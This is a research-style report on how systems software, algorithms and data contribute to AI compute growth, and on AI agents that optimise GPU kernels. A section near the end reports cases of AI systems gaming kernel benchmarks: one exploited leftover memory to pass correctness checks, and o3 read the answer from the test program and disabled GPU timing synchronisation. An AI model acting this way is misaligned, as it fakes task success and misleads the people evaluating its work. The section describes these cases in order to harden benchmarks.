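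Software still influences the design of large models, as it did the width of Beam's attention components. A researcher can now get a reasonable kernel for one chip fairly quickly, but running an unusual design across thousands of chips may take a team of engineers. When a new chip comes out, specialists update the popular kernels first, so kernels for unusual designs again arrive later. AI systems that write kernels could reduce this delay.

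### The Transformer as a test case

Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. At the time, recurrent networks dominated work on language. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates an internal state, so even in training it cannot start on a token before finishing the previous one. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

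A recurrent network that trains on 64 texts together uses each parameter for 64 tokens at every step. In BF16, that is about 64 FLOP per byte of parameters, while an H100 needs about 295 to reach its peak speed. Under the roofline model, the chip can therefore reach at most 22% of that peak, unless the parameters fit in on-chip memory. A Transformer training on 64 texts of 1,000 tokens uses each parameter for 64,000 tokens at a time, so memory bandwidth no longer limits its main multiplications.

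The Transformer's success supports the view that efficient use of hardware speeds up research, since the design let developers train larger models on more text with the same chips. It also looks like a hardware lottery, in which a method wins because it suits the available hardware. Recurrent networks may have lost because they ran slowly on GPUs, even if they learned as much from each FLOP. Kernel programmers then spent years optimising attention, which made it harder for other architectures to catch up.

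Software probably did not decide the original contest between Transformers and recurrent networks. In 2017, NVIDIA's cuDNN library already had fast kernels for recurrent networks, while FlashAttention did not appear until 2022. The Transformer did well without special kernels because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs and their libraries already handled efficiently. Its advantage is also largely limited to training and reading prompts. Like a recurrent network, it generates text one token at a time, but its KV cache grows with each token, while a recurrent network's state stays the same size.

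Partly for that reason, some recent models combine full attention with layers that keep a compact summary of the text, much as recurrent networks did. Developers can now train many such layers in parallel, using kernels written for them. The return of this approach suggests that the Transformer's training speed pushed some useful ideas aside for several years. But many of these models still use some full attention layers despite the memory they require, so speed probably doesn't fully explain the Transformer's success.

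## Do capability forecasts leave systems software out?

Most forecasts of AI capabilities include the effects of systems software, but they count them as growth in computing power and rarely give them a separate term. The usual method is to project how much compute developers will use in their largest training runs, multiply it by the expected gain in compute efficiency, and compare the resulting effective compute with the amount a future capability might require.

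*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes several well-known models that work this way. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which gave 2050 as its median date for roughly human-level AI, converted expected algorithmic progress into extra training compute. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE multiply training compute by software efficiency, where "software" means better algorithms. Both also include the effect of AI systems that automate research.

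Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lets the user adjust spending on training, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress, and the compute that a transformative model would need, but it has no separate term for utilisation. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, includes a figure for model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), but holds it at 40% while the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year.

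### Where each gain appears

A faster kernel doesn't change how many FLOP a capability needs, so its effect appears as growth in training compute rather than in compute efficiency. Other changes to systems software can appear under headings that seem to refer to hardware.

| Change | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Better optimiser, model design or data | Compute efficiency |
| Faster kernels, less waiting for the network | MFU, or nowhere if the forecaster holds MFU fixed |
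| Parallelism that makes a larger cluster usable | Number of chips |
| Checkpoints and automatic recovery | Training time |
| Training in FP8 instead of BF16 | Peak speed per chip |
| Faster serving | Price per token |
| Faster experiments | Compute efficiency of later models |

### Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth

Epoch AI measured the growth of training compute using 63 models published since 2018, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. It then estimated how fast three contributing factors had grown.

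| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. Multiplying the three growth rates gives only about 3.6-fold a year, since Epoch AI doesn't know every factor for every model. For models with complete data, the product of the factors grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct estimate.

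Epoch AI had MFU figures for only 22 of the models, and among these MFU rose 1.1-fold a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2). If MFU were counted as a fourth factor, it would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute (interval 0% to 12%). Epoch AI left it out because the sample and the effect were both small. Over six years, MFU would grow 1.8-fold at this rate, while training compute grows about 5,300-fold.

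Even the direction of the MFU trend is uncertain. MFU roughly doubled from GPT-3 in 2020 to Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, a rise of almost 1.2-fold a year, but it fell slightly from GPT-3 to Beam in 2026.

The figure for chip speed also includes some software progress. Epoch AI uses each chip's theoretical peak speed for the number format used in training, so a developer that moves from BF16 to FP8 on the same chips appears to have chips twice as fast. On NVIDIA's GB200, that change made DeepSeek-V3 training only 22% faster, so the method would show chip speed doubling and MFU falling sharply. Because the breakdown leaves out MFU, it attributes the full doubling to hardware, even though the actual gain is smaller and depends on software to make 8-bit training reliable.

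### Does a 7% share understate software?

At Epoch AI's rates, the number of chips in a frontier run grew about 23-fold over six years, and training time grew about 13-fold. Developers could not have used that many chips, or run them for that long, with the software they had at the start. By this argument, part of the growth that the breakdown attributes to chips and training time is due to software.

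How much credit systems software deserves depends on how far utilisation would have fallen with unchanged software, which nobody has measured. CoreWeave's MLPerf results give a rough guide. When the company trained DeepSeek-V3 on four times as many chips, it needed 46% more chip time, a loss of about 17% in efficiency with each doubling. If frontier developers had suffered that loss throughout a 23-fold expansion, utilisation would have fallen to 42% of its original level. Software that prevented this fall would have made utilisation 2.4 times what it would otherwise have been. Combined with the 1.8-fold rise in MFU, that would bring software's contribution to about 4.2-fold, or a sixth of the growth in training compute.

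That figure could be too high or too low. CoreWeave trained the same model each time, whereas frontier developers also enlarge the model and the batch, which makes a big cluster easier to use fully. But CoreWeave used 2026 software, and 2018 software might not have worked on the larger clusters at all.

A forecaster can reply that the measured trend already includes all this work. If engineers continue to keep large clusters usable, extrapolating the trend gives the right answer, and adding a software term would count their work twice. Large clusters also need faster networks, more electricity and more money, and if each input got full credit for the growth that depended on it, the shares would add up to far more than 100%.

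The reply is convincing for forecasts that extend an existing trend. It is much less convincing as an account of the past, because a factor can be essential without growing, and a breakdown of growth rates would not show that. A policymaker who read the 7% as the loss from having no systems engineers would badly underestimate that loss.

### When the omission would mislead a forecast

If MFU stays constant, at 40% for example, useful compute grows as fast as peak compute, so ignoring MFU does not bias a forecast of growth. Errors arise when MFU changes, and they matter less the faster training compute grows. At 4.17-fold a year, a twofold error in MFU equals less than six months of growth. If training compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same error would equal 1.7 years of growth.

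Dean's assumption of 40% of peak is reasonable for a well-tuned run. NVIDIA's later DeepSeek-V3 test on the GB200 reached about 42% of the chip's BF16 peak. The same assumption would overstate Beam's compute by a factor of 2.2, since Beam averaged 18%. Forecasts that assume new chips run at full speed from the day they arrive will also predict progress too early, because software takes time to mature, as it did for the GB200. Such errors affect comparisons between countries or companies more than forecasts of the overall frontier, since two clusters with the same peak speed can run software of very different quality.

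*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) argues that forecasters should stop relying on a few hardware measures. It puts MFU at 35% to 50% for well-optimised work and as low as 10% to 20% for the rest. These figures alone do not show that growth forecasts are wrong, because the gap may be stable. The paper's argument about new kinds of chip is stronger. Groq's accelerator, for example, has none of the high-bandwidth memory used in GPUs and instead moves data at 150 terabytes per second from memory built into the chip. Anyone who tracked only high-bandwidth memory would score it at zero.

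Shafiq and Biewer propose a separate growth model for each type of chip, covering its design, its manufacture and the software that runs on it. They accept that GPUs will probably remain dominant until 2028, so simple extrapolation may not cause large errors before then.

Omitting systems software matters most in scenarios where the supply of chips stops growing. Software then has to improve execution speed on existing hardware, and the trend in chip numbers no longer includes that improvement, although the ceiling on MFU still limits how large it can be.

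### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes divides up the gains differently. Of his categories, only "optimisations" consists mainly of systems software.

| Kind | Examples | Byrnes's rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Transformer, optimisers, mixture-of-experts | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the well-tuned Transformer itself |
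| Longer texts | Smaller KV caches | Important, but no figure |
| Optimisations | Parallelism, FlashAttention, narrower number formats | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, or 3× once the easy gains are gone |
| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic data, training on a larger model's output | Important, but no general figure |
| Changes that efficiency does not describe | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | None |

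Models' ability to process longer texts also depends partly on systems software. Byrnes notes that beyond a fairly short length, the original Transformer's memory demands would have reduced chip utilisation to almost nothing. The changes that solved this altered the model's design, but their main purpose was to make it run efficiently on chips.

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost could be the product of a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisations and 8-fold from data. Optimisations would then account for 14% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. He chose these numbers to show that his account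 was plausible, rather than measuring them. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a similar estimate of 2.25-fold, but it also starts from GPT-2's cost, so it doesn't independently confirm his.

Some estimates of algorithmic progress deliberately include systems software. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and his definition covered better ways of running a model on its hardware. At that rate, gains would compound to about 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes accepts that progress may have been slower in the past, but he still takes the claim to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold, which he finds hard to believe. He suspects some double counting. A forecaster who multiplied Amodei's fourfold by Epoch AI's 4.17-fold growth in training compute would count any rise in MFU twice.

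### How fast compute efficiency is growing

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a reduction of roughly threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period.

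Anson Ho, who led that study, gathers later estimates in the Epoch AI essay on software progress. They include work by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), by Scher (2025), and by Ho with other colleagues (2025). Some of the ranges in the table are 95% or 80% intervals, while others show the spread between groups of models.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× |
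| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct comparison of models | 10× | 2–400× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), simpler regression | 20× | 7–40× |
| Scher, overall expectation | 20× | 2–200× |
| Anson Ho's own judgement in 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |

Scher used the more direct of two common methods. For a given level of capability, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the minimum fell 60-fold a year on a weighted average across capability levels, and 16-fold a year at the median.

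With so few models, this method can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 244 million over a year.

Scher's method also measures how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because followers can train small models on a strong model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its parent model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

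The other common method fits an equation that relates capability to compute and time, so its results depend on the equation chosen. Ho acknowledges that his model assumed every developer had equally good software at any given time, which is false. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the results either way, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times lower. Benchmarks are another problem, because developers can improve a model's scores more than its general ability.

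Ho still thinks a gain of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods support it. One simple comparison supports the lower part of his range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

This uncertainty is far larger than any error Epoch AI introduced by omitting MFU. Over six years, Ho's interval of 2- to 50-fold a year compounds to between 64-fold and 16 billion-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for MFU. The uncertainty has also had larger practical consequences. Ho cites an argument that Cotra's 2050 forecast may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated progress in algorithms and data.

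### Gains that grow with scale

If compute efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as compute-efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds a gain this large hard to explain by new algorithms alone, because the two models' designs are too similar. One possible explanation is that some algorithms save a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

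Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed individual parts of a small Transformer, such as its optimiser or the way it represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch from older networks to the Transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but combining the changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, the total was about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

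They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. For both, the loss above an unavoidable minimum fell as a power of training compute:

Transformer: loss above minimum ∝ compute^−0.093

LSTM: loss above minimum ∝ compute^−0.067

Halving this part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a Transformer, but about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a 7.9-fold advantage at the higher of two loss levels and a 29-fold advantage at the lower one.

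A second scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens. Under the rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with 10,000 times as much compute would use about 830 times as many parameters but only 12 times as many tokens. In 2022, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow at about the same rate, which means about 100 times as many of each. Following the 2020 rule therefore wasted little compute in small runs but much more in large ones.

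Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7× |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times the total, and better data, better tokenisation or many small improvements might explain the difference.

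The total is extrapolated from experiments that ran for three days on eight V100s to runs more than 10,000 times as large. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed at a compute level within the experiments. If the curves were fixed in a less favourable way, it would range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTM. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust to these uncertainties than the total is.

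It may even be too cautious, because Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts models a constant twofold advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, one sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

Because the measured gain from an algorithm can depend on scale, systems software can indirectly affect estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose better kernels let a developer double the FLOP in a Transformer run without changing the algorithm. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would then need about 2.6 times as much compute as before to match the new model. An analyst who used the LSTM as the reference would count the extra factor of 1.3 as algorithmic progress, while one who used an ordinary Transformer would count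 none. Gundlach and colleagues find that the same series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models appears to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

Forecasts that extrapolate compute and algorithmic progress separately could go wrong if compute growth slows, because measured algorithmic progress would slow with it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their FLOP-based measure misses FlashAttention and parallelism. But developers needed such software to reach the scale at which the Transformer's advantage became large.

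### How much of the gain comes from data

Better data could explain another large part of the measured progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, mostly because its training data is larger and closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. He also cites the revenues of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which are about $1 billion each. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence and suggests testing the claim directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

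Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, and his co-author Han ran a small version of this test for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

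Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains seem to overlap. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, but their joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. Benchmark noise may explain some of the difference.

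The result may also not hold for frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large one can also learn from lower-quality text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful as compute grew. The result also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes code and scientific papers, scored worse than those trained on the older and much smaller OpenWebText, probably because the tests consist mainly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

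Gundlach and colleagues estimate a much smaller effect from data, at most threefold. The estimates differ partly because the teams measured different things. Better-chosen data can greatly raise benchmark scores without making a model much better at predicting ordinary text, which is what loss measures. This may also help explain why Scher's benchmark-based estimate is so much higher than the threefold estimate in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study.

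Patel and Han argue that work on models mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, and they list FlashAttention and other kernel work among the examples. This supports the view that growth accounts understate the contribution of systems software, although their experiment did not test it. Their largest runs were too small to have most of the problems that such software solves.

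### What falling prices include

Estimates based on prices do include systems software. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. They then compared only open models, to reduce the effect of changing profit margins, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. They attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to algorithmic efficiency.

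That remainder includes everything that lets a provider do the same task with less hardware. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.56. A serving engine that raises throughput by 50% cuts the cost to $0.37 with the same model and chip. A price-based study would count this as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, but a study of training FLOP would not count it.

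Serving software could account for a substantial part of the threefold gain. H100 throughput on one MLPerf test rose 1.5-fold between the 2024 and 2025 rounds. If providers gained as much, better models would account for the remaining twofold gain. But one test over one year is weak evidence, and Byrnes thinks the main cause is developers training small models on the output of large models that keep improving. Whatever software's share, forecasters should not use the price-based threefold figure as a growth rate for training efficiency. It is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), but the two figures measure different things.

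### Why post-training is poorly measured

Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, has driven much of the recent progress, but few developers publish how much compute they use for it. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how quickly the compute needed for a given result is falling. Ho lists only three estimates, and they are hard to compare:

- Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that individual techniques were usually worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute.
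- Anthropic gave an informal figure of threefold a year, without explaining it.
- Ho and Berg (2025) found that early reasoning models were worth about a tenfold increase in compute on science and mathematics benchmarks.

Reasoning models also generate many more tokens per answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. A measure that counts only training compute will make them look more efficient than they are. Reinforcement learning also seems to work poorly in small models. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale but finds no conclusive evidence, partly because the results also depend on all the earlier stages of training.

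When compute figures are missing, gains from systems software can look like algorithmic progress. Suppose two developers pretrain identical models, but one has a reinforcement learning system that produces twice as many rollouts on the same chips. That developer's finished model will probably be better. An analyst who knows only that pretraining compute was equal will credit the difference to a better algorithm, but would attribute it to extra compute if they could count the rollouts. Developers usually keep such figures secret, though Reflection AI has disclosed figures for Beam.

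## How much are AI systems improving the software they run on?

Human engineers produced most of the software gains behind existing trends, but AI agents now do a growing share of the work. Kernels suit them well because an agent can check a new kernel's output against a slow, trusted version, time both, and know within minutes whether the change helped. A new training method takes far longer to judge, as the comparisons of FP4 recipes showed.

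### Propose, test and select

The best-documented system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues of Google DeepMind describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It works in a loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that scores any version of the program.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt together with their scores.
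3. A language model proposes edits to one of them.
4. The system compiles and runs the edited program, checks its output and measures its speed.
5. Promising versions go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

The database keeps varied programs as well as the fastest ones, because a slower program may contain an idea that is useful later. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the same loop to encryption code, notes that only correct, highly ranked programs return to the database.

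AlphaEvolve, built by Novikov and colleagues, uses two models, a fast one to produce many candidates and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions. It runs quick tests first so that bad candidates don't take up time on slower ones. It needs thousands of samples from a model and can change hundreds of lines of code, whereas an earlier system, FunSearch, needed millions of samples and could change only 10 to 20 lines. On two mathematical problems, removing the evolutionary database or the background information in the prompts made results worse. Using only a small model also made results worse on one of the problems, so the system should improve as models do.

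### Gains in Google's own systems

By May 2025, Google was already using several of AlphaEvolve's programs.

| Target | Gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini | 23% faster on average | Timing on real TPUs, including array sizes not used in the search |
| Gemini training as a whole | 1% less time | None described |
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | Simulation on recent data, then measurement across the fleet |

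The kernel ran faster because AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing block sizes for tiling. It could change only that rule, not the mathematics, so its changes were unlikely to make the kernel incorrect.

The difference between 23% and 1% follows from how little of the training time the kernel takes. If a kernel takes a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, then:

share of total time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

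With s = 1.23 and a total saving of 1%, f is about 5%, so even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only that much. In the illustrative run of 10,000 H100s for 90 days, a 1% saving is about 22 hours, worth about $430,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That saving easily justifies the effort, but halving the training time would take 69 such improvements. Frontier training compute has been growing about 4.2-fold a year, so a 1% gain is equivalent to about two and a half days of that growth.

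The scheduling gain came from a formula short enough to check by hand. A machine that runs out of memory while it still has free processor cores can't accept more jobs, and those cores go to waste. For each machine, let c be the share of its free cores that a new job would use and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's score is:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The scheduler gives priority to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 free cores and 16 free gigabytes scores −3, since c and m are both 0.5. A machine with 8 free cores and 80 free gigabytes scores −5.8, because the job would use half of its free cores but only a tenth of its free memory. The formula therefore gives higher scores to machines whose free cores and memory are in similar proportion to what the job needs. Google chose this rule over one from deep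 reinforcement learning partly because engineers could understand and debug it.

The 0.7% applies to Google's computers in general, many of which do not train AI models, so it shouldn't be added to the 1% saving in Gemini training.

AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32% speedup in a FlashAttention kernel used to serve a model on GPUs, and a 15% speedup in the code around it. It did this by editing the compiler's intermediate code, which people rarely modify. The system tested every change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

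The saving in labour may matter more than the gain in speed. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to tune the Gemini kernel from several months of engineering to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original time as weeks. Either way, engineers can now tune kernels for new chips or unusual models that would not have justified the earlier effort, which could reduce the advantage that familiar designs get from well-tuned software. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said that feedback into the next version of AlphaEvolve took months.

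A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in TPU design. The system took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, which had previously taken people months. It also reduced the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage by 20%. The announcement includes no newer figure for Gemini's total training time, so the 1% reduction from 2025 is still the best measure of the effect on a frontier model.

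Outside Google, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, made its molecular models about four times as fast to train and run. Gains this large suggest that the original code had more room for improvement than Gemini's. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 training in JAX became nearly ten times as fast after NVIDIA's engineers worked on it. Klarna's model also got better, so some of the speedup may have come from changes to the model or training method.

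### AI-written kernels at other companies

NVIDIA's engineers built a simple version of the loop in February 2025. Their program checked each kernel written by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and used the result to write a new prompt. After about 15 minutes per problem, it produced correct kernels for all the simplest problems in a public benchmark and 96% of those at the next level. These figures measure correctness, which is easier to achieve than a useful gain in speed.

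By 2026, agents could improve on expert code. *AVO* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes an agent that worked on attention kernels for the B200 for seven days without human help. Its best kernels were up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Stashuk, Yu and Shah achieved a similar improvement that year, 7.3% on average, although the agent's figures are best cases. FlashAttention-4 was already close to the chip's limits, so neither people nor agents could have gained much more on this operation.

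Meta runs many models on several types of chip, including its own. *KernelEvolve* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes kernels for all of these chips and cuts development time from weeks to hours. Good kernels for a less common chip can matter more than a few per cent more speed on NVIDIA's, because without them a company may be unable to run some models on that chip at all.

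Anthropic tests its models on similar work and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. In one test, a model has to speed up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. The speedup was about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

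The trend is good evidence that models are getting better at optimisation, but the 52-fold speedup is weak evidence of how much they could speed up a real training run. The test starts with untuned code, whereas the best H100 runs already exceed 50% MFU, so they could not become even twice as fast.

Anthropic has also had to change its hiring test for performance engineers, which gave applicants two hours to speed up a program on a simulated accelerator. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), by Tristan Hume of Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human results within that limit, although people could still do better with unlimited time. Newer models may now match those results too.

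OpenAI's figures are less favourable to agents on this kind of software. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the company's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and passed 79% of tests on checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Part of the difference is probably that improving one kernel is a small, separate problem with a clear score, whereas a serving engine has to coordinate caching, batching and communication across many chips.

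### Benchmarks for kernel writing

Companies choose which successes to publish, so tests with a fixed set of problems are a useful check. The standard one, *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), has 250 problems, from single operations to complete models, each with a reference program in PyTorch. The main measure, fast_p, is the share of problems for which a model writes a kernel that is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. For example, if a model writes correct kernels for 60 out of 100 problems, and 15 of those kernels are faster than PyTorch, its fast_1 is 15%. In early 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the problems when given one attempt per problem.

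Models did much better with more attempts. That same month, METR tested agents on a corrected version of the benchmark and found an average speed-up of 1.8 times when it chose the best kernel for each problem. The low score for single attempts had understated what the models could do with repeated attempts and failures discarded.

The choice of problem also has a large effect on the results. In May 2025, Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang at Stanford published AI-written kernels in 32-bit arithmetic, one of which normalised data almost five times as fast as PyTorch. Existing 32-bit kernels were easier to beat because NVIDIA and others had put little effort into them. In the 16-bit arithmetic that real models use, the AI-written kernels ran matrix multiplication at 52% of PyTorch's speed and attention at 9%. Less than a year later, agents were beating the best 16-bit attention kernels, which is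 a much larger advance than the change in average KernelBench scores would suggest.

### How false speed-ups arise

An agent that optimises a score will also find mistakes in how the score is calculated. The best-known example is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Within a day or so, outside users found that some of the code didn't do the required work, and that one kernel with a large reported gain ran about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

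A kernel can pass a correctness check without computing anything if the test program runs the reference version first and then frees the memory that held its answer. The new kernel may receive the same block of memory for its output. If it writes nothing to that block, the reference answer is still there, so the kernel passes the check and appears extremely fast.

Timing measurements can also be wrong, because the host processor doesn't wait for a kernel to finish. If a kernel takes 5 microseconds to launch and a millisecond to run, a timer that stops right after the launch records only 5 microseconds, making the kernel seem 200 times as fast as it is. The test program has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the timer.

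Some problems are also too easy to pass. If the correct outputs are all about 0.001 and the test accepts errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that always returns zero will pass. If the test repeats the same input, a program can save its first answer and return it every time.

Stronger models have exploited tests more directly. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a fast kernel, searched the running test program for the correct answer and returned it. The model also disabled the command that made the timer wait for the GPU. Its submission scored very well, though a human engineer would not consider it a solution.

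Benchmark designers have responded by fixing the tests. Later in 2025, Lange and colleagues at Sakana published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduced a benchmark that removes faulty problems and tests kernels under more varied conditions. Other sensible precautions are to fill the output memory with invalid numbers before each run, keep the reference answers in a separate process, and use new inputs of several sizes.

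The roofline model is another check that an agent can't change. Adding two arrays of a billion BF16 numbers requires moving 6 gigabytes, which takes at least 1.8 milliseconds on an H100, so a test that reports 0.1 milliseconds is wrong. Many of the largest speedups claimed for AI-written kernels would fail this check, because ordinary PyTorch kernels for simple operations are already within a small factor of the limit.

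Google's results are more credible because they don't depend on a single score. Google measured the scheduler's gain across its fleet after deployment, and the attention kernel had to pass human review. Both checks take longer than an automated test, which limits how much of the process can run without people.

### Agents that improve a training script

Improving a whole training script is harder than writing a kernel, because faster code, a better optimiser and a different model can all improve the result. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on such scripts from the nanoGPT speedrun. In each of 19 tasks, an agent starts with one record-setting script and tries to match the speed of the next record. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human improvement. Even with a description or pseudocode of the solution, the best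 agent recovered less than half.

That benchmark used models from early 2025, and agents soon did much better on a similar task. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small project in which an agent edits a training script, trains for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the model's predictions have improved. In about two days, an agent tried roughly 700 changes to nanochat and found around 20 that helped. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, even though Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand.

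Because each trial runs for a fixed time, a faster kernel and a better learning algorithm both count as improvements. Many of the changes Karpathy described altered the model or its training settings, so most of the 11% probably came from compute efficiency, not systems software. The improvements carried over from a smaller model to a larger one, but both were tiny by frontier standards.

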